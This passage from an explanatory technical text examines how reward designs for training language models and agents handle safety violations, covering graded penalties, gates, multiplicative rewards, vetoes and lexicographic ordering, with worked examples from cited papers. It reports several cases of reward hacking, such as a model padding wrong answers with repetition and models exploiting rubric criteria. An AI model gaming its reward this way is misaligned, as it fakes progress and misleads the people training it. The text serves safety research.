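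HERO still loses some information because it stretches the reward model's scores for each problem to fill the available range. The best of several mediocre solutions to one problem can therefore score as high as the best of several excellent solutions to another. Tao and colleagues also found that giving wrong answers different scores helped more than giving right answers different scores, which suggests that scoring all failures the same discards useful information.

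### When a worse violation costs no more

If every violation scores −1, an agent that reveals one customer's phone number gets the same score as an agent that publishes the whole customer database. Unsafe outputs still score below safe ones, but the reward gives the agent no incentive to prefer the smaller leak.

Economists call this a problem of *marginal deterrence*, the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a larger offence more heavily. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, used it to explain why the law should not punish every offence as harshly as possible. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law does not deter someone who has committed the assault from going on to murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Stigler concluded that the expected penalty (its size multiplied by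 the chance of receiving it) should rise with the expected gain from the offence.

The penalty need not rise in proportion to the harm. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) found that the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm for less harmful acts. For more harmful acts, the answer depends on the costs of monitoring and punishment. This result does not apply directly to training, because a designer can subtract points for free. Stigler's basic point still applies, because it requires only that the larger offence carry the larger penalty.

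The training method for DeepMind's early Atari agents removed such differences. Each game had its own scoring scale, so the researchers used *reward clipping*, which turned every gain in points into 1 and every loss into −1. This let them use the same training settings for many games. But in *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost is worth 200, and after clipping each was worth 1. Twenty pellets then counted for twenty times as much as the ghost, although both are worth 200 points in the game.

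Clipping would do the same to violations, turning penalties of 1 and 100 both into −1. It would also undo the previous section's calculations for long tasks. If a designer calculated that a penalty of 15,000 was necessary, the training code would reduce it to 1.

Some rewards rank more serious violations above milder ones, which is worse than giving them all the same score. The Qwen3Guard hybrid reward leaves WorldPM scores below −10 unchanged for unsafe answers, so the more helpful of two such answers ranks higher. For a dangerous request, the more helpful answer may well be the more harmful one. The four-case reward ranks unsafe answers by whether they include a safety check, so a very dangerous answer with a check outscores a slightly unsafe one without one.

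### Grading violations by severity

The fix is to set v, the amount subtracted from the ceiling c, to the severity of the violation. With c at −0.5, leaking one phone number might have a severity of 0.1 and score −0.6, while publishing the database has a severity of 1 and scores −1.5. Both scores are still lower than that of any safe output.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, use a formula that also takes account of how helpful an unsafe answer is. They rate safety, S, and helpfulness, H, from −1 to 1, with S positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The reward is

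R = S × H + 2S = S × (H + 2).

Since H + 2 is always between 1 and 3, safe answers score above 0 and unsafe ones below it. An entirely unsafe answer (S = −1) scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it gives detailed, effective instructions. But there is no gap at 0, so a barely safe answer and a barely unsafe one can score almost the same. In *STAIR*, the model being trained rates its own answers, so a small error in its safety rating can give an unsafe answer a positive score.

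A reward can also grade severity within one of the terms it adds together. *PReMind* (2026) trains an assistant to respond to hazards it sees in images. One term of its reward gives 0.06 for adequate advice about the specific scene, −0.03 for generic advice and −0.08 for ignoring the hazard, then deducts a further 0.15 for explicitly harmful guidance. On this term, a response with harmful guidance scores at most −0.09, and one without it scores at least −0.08. The gap is only 0.01, so any other term that favours the harmful response by more than that can reverse the order.

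Scoring some failures above others also gives a model a new way to raise its score without succeeding. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward that depended on length. Correct answers scored from 2 for the shortest down to 1 for the longest. Wrong answers scored from −10 for the shortest up to nearly 0 for the longest, to encourage more reasoning on hard problems. Every correct answer scored above every wrong one, but with enough training the model began padding its reasoning on hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues reduced this with a penalty for repeated phrases.

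The reward sizes may help explain the padding. Lengthening a wrong answer could gain almost 10 points, while replacing a long wrong answer with an equally long correct one gained only about 1. An agent trained with severity grades could similarly learn to commit milder violations, or ones that only look milder to the grader, instead of stopping. A designer can reduce this incentive by making the gap between the ceiling and the floor larger than the range of severity grades. With a gap of 5 points and a severity range of 1, replacing a violation with a safe output gains at least 5 points, while making it milder gains at most 1.

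## Rules that cancel the bonuses when an output is unsafe

A *gate* is a rule that cancels or replaces the other reward terms when an output fails a condition such as safety. The simplest one pays the bonus total, B, only to safe outputs:

R = B if the output is safe, and R = 0 if it is not.

Sun and colleagues used a gate when they cancelled the step rewards of software agents that never submitted a patch. In the running chatbot example, where the bonuses total between 0 and 1.5, the simple gate gives these scores:

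| Answer | Total of bonuses | Penalty of 1 | Gate | Gate, plus 0.1 for safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Polished unsafe answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sloppy unsafe answer | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer doesn't need to know how large the bonuses can get. If a colleague adds a style bonus of 0.5, both unsafe answers still score 0. But the curt refusal also scores 0, so it ties with them until the designer adds a small constant to every safe answer's score.

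The gate also requires that the bonuses never total less than 0. If the length term runs from −0.3 to 0, a rambling refusal can score −0.3, which is lower than the 0 an unsafe answer gets. The gate even raises the score of an unsafe answer that would otherwise have scored −0.3.

### Switching to the safety score

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a gate that replaces one score with another. Meta had trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1. It had also tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. The reward was

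R = the safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15,

R = the helpfulness score, otherwise.

With invented scores, the rule ranks the four answers differently on tagged and untagged prompts:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward, tagged prompt | Reward, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Polished unsafe answer | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
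| Curt refusal | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Sloppy unsafe answer | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On the tagged prompt, both safe answers score above both unsafe ones, though the curt refusal scores highest because helpfulness no longer counts. On the untagged prompt, the polished unsafe answer scores above the refusal. The rule compares one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score, as if a safety score of 0.12 were better than a helpfulness score of 0.05.

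Before training, Meta converted the rewards with the logit function, ln(R / (1 − R)), and rescaled them, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. These steps keep the rewards in the same order but stretch gaps near 0 and 1 the most. The gap of 0.07 between the polished unsafe answer and the refusal becomes 0.95 before rescaling, while the same gap around 0.5 would become 0.28.

The inversion can occur only on prompts that Meta did not tag, so it probably affected few dangerous requests. A designer could remove it by rescaling the helpfulness scores to between 0.15 and 1, using 0.15 + 0.85 × helpfulness. The curt refusal would then earn 0.19, more than any answer that fell below the safety threshold.

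Squeezing the scores would not help with unsafe answers that score above the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of unsafe answers scored higher than that. On an untagged prompt, those answers would have kept their full helpfulness score.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies two scores. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and set

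R = h × s.

A clear violation gets s = 0 and a fully compliant answer s = 1, with borderline violations in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. These are invented scores for the question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge:

| Answer | Safety, s | Helpfulness, h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
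| Borderline answer with some of the figures | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vague safe answer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full unsafe answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Helpfulness can't raise the full unsafe answer's score, but it can raise the borderline answer's, which ends up 0.1 above the vague safe answer's. The curt refusal ties with the full unsafe answer, which may be tolerable in practice because a refusal that explains itself would score above 0.

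A violation with safety score s gets a reward of at most s, and a safe answer gets a reward equal to its helpfulness score h. The product therefore ranks every safe answer above every violation only if the lowest h among safe answers is higher than the highest s a violation can get.

Adding a constant k to helpfulness before multiplying would repair both faults:

R = s × (k + h).

With k = 2, safe answers earn 2 to 3, the borderline answer earns at most 1.5 and a clear violation earns 0. To keep every violation below every safe answer, k must exceed s / (1 − s), where s is the highest safety score a violation can get. So k must exceed 1 if violations can score up to 0.5, and 9 if they can score up to 0.9. The reward gaps between safe answers don't change, but borderline answers lose more. With k = 2, a fully helpful answer loses 1.5 points when its safety score drops from 1 to 0.5, compared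 with 0.5 points under the plain product. This strengthens the incentive to refuse when it is unclear whether an answer would count as safe.

OpenAI wanted borderline answers to earn some reward. Its earlier refusal training had taught models to judge the user's intent and either comply in full or refuse, which worked badly for ambiguous questions like the pyrotechnic one. Yuan and colleagues wanted the penalty to rise with the severity of the violation, so that a model would hold back the most usable details and do less harm when it failed. An all-or-nothing gate would give 0 both to an answer that was slightly too specific and to a complete set of instructions. But the product varies only for borderline cases, and every clear violation still earns 0.

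### How safe-completions performed

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair shared a training setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed only in safety training. One was trained with the old refusal method and the other with safe-completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many ways besides safety training.

The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* prompts, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

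In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Helpfulness was scored from 1 to 4, on safe answers only. Part of the increase on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2.

Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

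| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers gave the lowest of four ratings, clearly unsafe, a third less often with safe-completions in the controlled pair, and half as often to GPT-5 as to o3.

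The severity results are the most relevant to the graded penalty. A model rated the harmfulness of each unsafe answer, and in both pairs the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled pair is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole. It can't show how much the multiplication contributed, because the method also has a supervised stage that trains the model on examples of full answers, high-level answers and refusals with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that kept this stage but added the two scores instead of multiplying them.

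### Adding logarithms

A sum can behave like a product if its terms are logarithms. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Like Fu and colleagues, they convert each score into the probability that people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. The reward is

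R = ln(p_helpful) + ln(p_harmless) = ln(p_helpful × p_harmless).

If people judge the two qualities independently, the product is the probability that an answer is good on both, so the sum works as a logical "and". Otherwise, the product can be wrong. When half of people approve of an answer on each quality, the product is 25%, but if the same half approve on both, the true probability is 50%.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a 90% chance on both qualities, and another has 99% on one and 45% on the other. Adding the raw leads over the reference gives each answer about 4.4, because the second answer's large lead on one quality makes up for its deficit on the other. Multiplying the chances instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher.

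An unsafe answer can still rank above a safe one. Suppose the polished unsafe answer has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 10% chance of being harmless, while the curt refusal has chances of 5% and 95%. The products are 0.099 and 0.048, so the unsafe answer scores higher.

Neither logarithm can exceed 0, so an answer's total cannot exceed ln(p_harmless), however helpful it is. There is no lower limit, so the total keeps falling as violations get worse. An answer with a 1% chance of passing as harmless scores at most −4.6, and one with a 0.1% chance scores at most −6.9. Under OpenAI's multiplication, both would score roughly 0.

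Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared their logarithmic reward with the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The logarithmic reward won more often at every strength of the KL penalty. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled answers. They credit that result mainly to the "and" effect, since picking from samples leaves less room for reward hacking. An answer can beat the median on harmlessness and still be unsafe, so the experiments do not measure how often a violation outscored a safe answer.

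### One failed criterion cancels everything

Many recent rewards come from rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a *veto*, in which failing a critical criterion cancels the rewards from all the others.

The researchers needed the veto because their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria early in training. They examined outputs with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a new rubric to detect them. With that rubric in place, the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs subsided, and they could train for longer. They don't report the effect of the veto on its own. The finished model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, but that reflects the whole training recipe.

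*CARE* (2026), which also adds criteria against reward hacking during training, writes the veto as a formula:

R = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n,

where r is the ordinary rubric reward and each s is 1 if the answer passes a critical check and 0 if it fails. The intention is to make hacking unprofitable in every case, which works as long as r cannot be negative.

A veto works like the simple gate at the start of this section but has several conditions, so it has the same problem with ties. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) train agents with a reward that is the product of yes-or-no checks. On a malicious request, the agent earns 1 only if it ends its output properly, closes its reasoning section, calls no tool and clearly refuses. An agent that refuses but forgets to close its reasoning section gets 0, the same as an agent that carries out the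 request.

The wording of the check also mattered in their work. When the reward checked only for the marker that opens a tool call, the model could still try to call tools without it. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognise refusals and made a refusal part of the condition.

### How much a veto cancels

Which rewards a veto cancels matters as much as what triggers it. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives separate rewards for a correct final answer and for meeting the rubric. A confirmed pitfall cancels both. If it cancelled only the rubric reward, a response that fell into the pitfall but reached the right answer would still receive the answer reward.

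*RUBAS* (2026), a method for agent safety, has a narrower rule, under which an agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score only on that criterion's dimension. The reward is a weighted average over all dimensions. Suppose there are four equally weighted dimensions and the penalty score is 0. An agent that breaks a strict safety rule but scores 1 on the other three dimensions gets 0.75. A safe agent that scores 1 on safety and 0.6 on the other three gets 0.70. In this example, the penalty score would have to be below −2 to put every violation below every safe output.

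The fix for medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has a similar limit. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets all of them, so the model can no longer collect points for fragments of good advice. But the group scores are still added together. If the group on urgent care is worth 0.4 and the other groups total 0.6, an answer that fails only on urgent care scores 0.6, higher than the 0.4 for an answer that gets only urgent care right.

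*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them. An answer can therefore half meet one essential criterion and still earn a reward, as long as it fully meets the others. Suppose safety and accuracy are the essential criteria, with a weight of 0.3 each, and extras have a weight of 0.4. An answer that half meets the safety criterion and fully meets everything else gets 0.85, while a fully safe and accurate answer without the extras gets 0.6.

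### A product with a safety threshold

A designer can combine a product with a veto, so that safety counts by degrees above some minimum and nothing counts below it. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, do this for a system that leaves the language model unchanged. Their agent learns to pick among 11 ways of rewriting the model's instructions, and it tries again until the response is good enough. With quality q and safety s between 0 and 1, the reward is

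R = q⁶ × s⁴, if every critical safety measure reaches a threshold such as 0.8,

R = 0, otherwise.

Because the safety and quality scores are raised to high powers, a low score on either one sharply reduces the reward. A safe response with q = 0.3 earns only 0.0007, which is still more than the 0 that a violation gets. Above the threshold, quality counts for more than safety. A response with s = 0.8 and perfect quality earns 0.41 if it passes the critical checks, which is more than a perfectly safe response earns if its quality score is below about 0.86. This is reasonable if every response above the threshold is acceptable, but if the threshold is too low, an unsafe response can earn more than a safe one.

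Across four small language models, the average score was 0.305 without the system and 0.818 with it. The best fixed method of rewriting the instructions reached 0.807, so learning to choose among methods added little to the final score, though it needed fewer attempts. These averages use the product without the threshold, so they don't show how often a final response broke the safety condition. Orme and colleagues did not compare training with and without the threshold.

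### Adding terms to a gated reward

*AUDITPLAN* has a gate, but then adds other terms outside it. The plan that the model writes before answering names the type of threat and an action: answer, refuse or deflect. A base reward depends on the plan and the answer together:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a safe answer with a wrong plan is meant to stop the model from refusing everything without recognising what is dangerous. The full reward is the sum of five weighted terms, each between 0 and 1, for safety, not leaking secrets, the plan, usefulness and format.

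The paper does not give the weights of these added terms. With a correct plan, the safe answer leads by 4 points, so the added terms would have to favour the unsafe answer by more than that to undo the gate. With a wrong plan, the unsafe answer starts half a point ahead. If the two answers differ only in safety, the safety weight must be above 0.5 for the safe answer to score higher. At a weight of 0.3, the safe answer's starting score and safety term add up to −0.2, while the unsafe answer's add up to 0. With a malformed plan, only the added terms determine which answer scores higher.

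The base values also conflict with the researchers' stated aim, which was to rank safe answers with wrong plans above malformed outputs, and unsafe answers last. A reward of 0.5 for a safe answer with a wrong plan and −2 for every unsafe answer, whatever its plan, would match that order.

The trained models nevertheless did well. The comparison used a model with 3 billion parameters and 300 test prompts for each measure:

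| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Prompts that leaked secrets | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Reward for the answer alone | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Weighted sum, including the plan | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Gated reward | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The weighted sum and the gated reward used the same model, data and component scores, so this is a fairer test of gating than OpenAI's comparison. The gated figures are averages of three runs. The improvement on leaks is about two prompts out of 300, but the other two differences are large. The test supports a gate on the correctness of the plan, since the base reward gives a safe answer no credit unless the plan is correct.

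The researchers also tried other base values, with one run each. When they halved all three, to 1, −0.25 and −1, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time, no better than with the weighted sum. One run is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the added terms were large enough to compete with the smaller gate.

### What each form guarantees

Assuming that the safety scores are correct, each form limits what a violation can earn, and each needs a further condition before every violation scores below every safe output:

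| Form | Most that a violation can earn | Condition for separation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, untagged prompts | Just under 0.15 | No safe answer has a helpfulness score below 0.15 |
| Product | Its safety score | The least helpful safe answer has a higher helpfulness score than any violation's safety score |
| Sum of logarithms | ln(p_harmless) | Every safe answer has a higher p_helpful × p_harmless than any violation |
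| Veto on the whole reward | 0 | Every safe answer earns more than 0 |
| Gate inside a sum | Its base reward plus all the added terms | The gap in base reward exceeds the range of the added terms |

With a gate inside a sum, as with an ordinary penalty, the designer must recalculate the range whenever someone adds a bonus. The veto's condition is the easiest to meet, because adding 0.1 to every safe answer is enough if the bonuses cannot total less than 0. The designer can then score violations below 0 according to their severity, as under a ceiling.

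## Lexicographic order and the risk of a violation

Floors, ceilings and gates can put every unsafe output below every safe one. This is enough when a policy can choose its output exactly, because the highest-scoring output is then safe. But an agent that deletes old files to free space on a server may not know whether somebody still needs them. Training compares policies by average reward, and a policy that sometimes commits a violation can have a higher average than one that never does.

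Suppose the server agent earns 1 for a successful clean-up, 0 for leaving the server alone and −P for deleting records that someone needs. Any P above 0 gives separation. If a clean-up destroys needed records with probability p, its average reward is (1 − p) − pP. This is higher than 0, the reward for doing nothing, whenever

p < 1 / (1 + P).

The right-hand side is the *indifference probability*, the chance of a violation at which the risky policy and the safe one have the same expected reward.

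| Penalty, P | Indifference probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

With a penalty of 10, the best policy cleans up the server even if it destroys needed records one time in twelve.

The same calculation works for other scores. If a good result scores G, the safe fallback S and a violation V, the indifference probability is (G − S) / (G − V). In the earlier example with a floor and a ceiling, the safe partial answer scored 0.95, the curt refusal 0.12 and every violation −0.5. A chatbot that could not tell whether its answer would turn out to be safe would score higher by answering than by refusing, as long as the chance of a violation was below 57%. For the gate that paid an extra 0.1 for every safe answer, the figure is 92%. Both designs rank single answers correctly. (The audit of driving rewards used the same reasoning to convert crash penalties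 into kilometres per collision.)

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains agents to search for information before answering, also guarantees the order only of individual results, not of averages. Its reward is an answer score between 0 and 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one. But suppose one search strategy collects the full bonus and is right 60% of the time, while another collects no bonus and is right 80% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.85 and 0.80, so training favours the strategy that is wrong more often.

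### When a finite penalty is enough

A large enough penalty makes the safest policies score highest under two conditions. The other rewards must have known limits, and every policy that is riskier than the safest one must be riskier by at least some amount, δ. A riskier policy then gains at most the bonus range and loses at least δ × P, so it scores lower if

P > bonus range / δ.

In the running chatbot example, the bonus range was 1.5, and any penalty above 1.5 ranked the outputs correctly. If risky policies add at least 1 percentage point to the chance of a violation, the penalty must exceed 150 to rank the policies correctly. If they add as little as one in a million, it must exceed 1.5 million.

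A task with finitely many states and actions always has a smallest difference in risk, but the designer rarely knows what it is. Controllability, from the discussion of long tasks, was an attempt to measure this difference.

In other tasks, the difference in risk between two choices can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a car on a busy road is safest at 40 km/h, because driving more slowly makes collisions from behind more likely. Driving slightly faster than 40 saves time and adds almost no risk. A larger penalty brings the speed with the highest average reward closer to 40, but that speed stays slightly above 40 however large the penalty is.

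### Preferences that no single number can express

Can any reward express a complete refusal to trade safety for something else? Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, gives a precise answer. The theory compares *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It starts from four assumptions, or axioms, about a person's preferences:

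- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

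Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms can give each outcome a single number, called its utility, and rank lotteries by their average utility. The indifference probability is an example of continuity: with a penalty of 100, a clean-up that goes wrong one time in 101 is exactly as good as leaving the server alone. Someone who would refuse any chance of destroying the records, however small, violates continuity.

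In 1954, Hausner showed that without continuity, averages can still represent the preferences, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one. The lists are compared by their most important number first, and the next number matters only if there is a tie. This order is called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order.

No single number can replace such a list when both risk and benefit vary continuously. At each level of risk, a useful plan would have to score above a useless one, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different risks could not overlap, because any safer plan must score above any riskier one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

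Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply Hausner's theorem to reinforcement learning. They replace continuity with an axiom called *Safety First*, under which a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with none. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries. They prove that preferences of this kind always lead to a reward with two parts:

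reward = (0, usefulness) for a safe outcome,

reward = (−1, 0) for the unsafe one.

The average of the safety part is the negative of the probability of a violation. A policy that is less likely to commit a violation therefore always ranks higher, and usefulness affects the ranking only between policies with equal probabilities of a violation.

In multi-step tasks, an episode that ends in a violation receives a total reward of (−1, 0), whatever the agent earned beforehand. A car that crashes, for example, would lose its progress points. But all violations receive the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a minor violation to a serious one.

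The paper illustrates the result with a small map where an agent has four moves. Leaving certain squares has a 10% chance of causing the unsafe outcome, and other squares give a reward. From one square, the agent goes left because that route is safer, even though it gives up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right, where the reward is larger. The agent needs both the probability of a violation and the expected reward to decide.

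Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that with lexicographic rewards, as with ordinary ones, a single fixed rule for choosing actions is best from every starting point. The theorem requires every part of the reward to be discounted, so it does not directly cover the Safety First reward, whose safety part is undiscounted. A similar result seems likely for tasks that always end.

These results bear on an older dispute. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, and that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that methods for handling several separate goals do more than solve special cases, and that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

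Hausner's theorem supports the reply in principle, since strict priority is not a weighted combination. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler, single reward may still be enough in practice when the environment is known and fixed, because a designer can then look for a large enough penalty. The case for separate goals is strongest when the designer does not know how small the differences in risk can be.

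### Learning a policy with ordered goals

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) introduces ordered goals with a story about a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other. The donkey cannot bear to lose either, so it never moves and starves. The solution is to rank eating first but count food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. Every policy that provides enough food then ties on the first goal, and the one that loses the fewest plates wins. Without the cut-off, a policy that provided slightly more food would win however many plates it lost.

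Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general family of learning algorithms. The simplest keeps a separate table of estimates for each goal. An entry Q(s, a) estimates the future return for that goal if the agent takes action a in state s. For safety, with a reward of −1 for a violation and no discounting, the estimate is minus the chance of a violation. The algorithm repeats these steps:

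1. Look up the safety estimate for every available action, and keep the actions whose estimates are within a small tolerance, τ, of the best.
2. Among those, keep the actions whose usefulness estimates are within τ of the best, and pick one at random. Occasionally, pick any action at all, to explore.
3. Take the action and observe the next state, s′, and the reward for each goal, R.
4. Move each goal's estimate for that action towards R + γ × (the best estimate for that goal in s′).

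When the algorithm updates usefulness in step 4, it considers only the actions in s′ that would pass the safety filter. Otherwise the estimate would include rewards from unsafe actions that the agent won't take.

Suppose the server agent has these estimates:

| Action | Chance of destroying needed records | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all temporary files | 2% | 0.9 |
| Delete logs over a year old | 0.01% | 0.6 |
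| Leave the server alone | 0% | 0 |

With a safety tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, only the last two actions pass the filter, and the agent deletes the old logs. With a tolerance of 0.001 points, it leaves the server alone.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually learns the best policy under the strict order. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training. The tolerance must also be smaller than any difference between the values of two actions, and nobody knows those differences in advance. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, but usefulness affects the choice under a strict order only when there is an exact tie. Skalse and colleagues presumably meant the smallest difference between unequal values.

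For larger tolerances, the loss on the most important goal is provably at most τ / (1 − γ). With τ at 0.1 percentage points and γ at 0.99, the limit is 10 percentage points, because small losses at each step can add up.

They also developed versions that adjust the policy directly, increasing usefulness while holding the safety score close to the level it has already reached. These versions optimize a weighted sum of the goals, but the algorithm keeps changing the weights during training, so the designer does not have to choose them.

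The experiments compared these algorithms with three that instead limit the amount of harm. Each algorithm was trained ten times on each of three simulated tasks.

- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost for leaving a safe area. All the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The version with a filter, using a neural network in place of the tables, earned the most reward of the safer ones.
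- In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and one move in ten is random. The filter version was the safest of all but earned no reward. The versions that adjust the policy directly were about as safe as two of the comparison methods and earned more.
- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic. Every algorithm collided about as often as a car taking random actions, but they still learned to reach the destination more often.

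Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as a graceful failure, since the agent improves on the less important goal when the more important one is too hard. This is worrying for a safety rule, because the agent kept driving even though ranking collision avoidance first had not made collisions rare.

Tables and filters need a list of actions, but a robot arm that can move by any amount has no such list. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to continuous movements. The method first learns the most important task without restrictions and marks the actions that are within a tolerance of the best for that task. When it learns the next task, it gives every other action a value of minus infinity, which is effectively an infinite penalty.

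### Steeply spaced weights

A designer can also imitate a strict order within a single sum by making each weight larger than all the less important ones combined. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) does this for a car that plans its path a few moments ahead. The planner searches for the best path directly instead of learning by trial and error, but the same reward could be used in training.

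The rules run from most to least important, and each has a score ρ that is positive if the path obeys the rule and negative if it does not. With N rules and a constant a greater than 2, rule i adds

a^(N − i + 1), if the path obeys it, plus ρ / N in either case.

The second term only breaks ties, because the researchers keep ρ between −a/2 and a/2. With a = 2.01 and three rules, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Obeying only the top rule earns 8.12 and obeying only the other two earns 6.05, a gap of 2.07 that the tie-breaking terms are too small to reverse. With ten rules, the weights range from 2.01 for the lowest rule to about 1,076 for the highest.

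In simulated tests, this reward produced sensible choices without tuning between scenes. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner changed lanes if there was a gap and used the shoulder if there was not. If its own car was moving slowly enough to stop, it stopped, which broke only a low-ranking rule about minimum speed. Each plan took about a tenth of a second to compute.

The search uses a smooth approximation of the reward so that it can calculate how small changes in the path affect the score. The proof covers only the original reward. In the approximation, a path on the boundary of a rule gets half of that rule's weight whether it barely obeys or barely breaks the rule, so the order can fail there.

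A more serious limitation is that Veer and colleagues assume the planner knows how other vehicles will move and leave uncertainty to future work. Their weights rank known paths correctly, but can make very risky paths score best when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a car can avoid any chance of a collision by crossing a solid line, which breaks the second rule. The top weight is only 2.01 times the next one, so staying in the lane has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a collision exceeds about 50%. With ten rules, a planner maximising expected reward would accept a collision risk of up to almost 99% to obey the lower nine.

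Steeper weights would reduce this tolerance. For all the lower rules together to justify a risk of at most 0.1%, a would have to be about 1,001, and the top weight for ten rules would be about 10³⁰. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so the weights of the four least important rules would be lost to rounding when added to the top weight.

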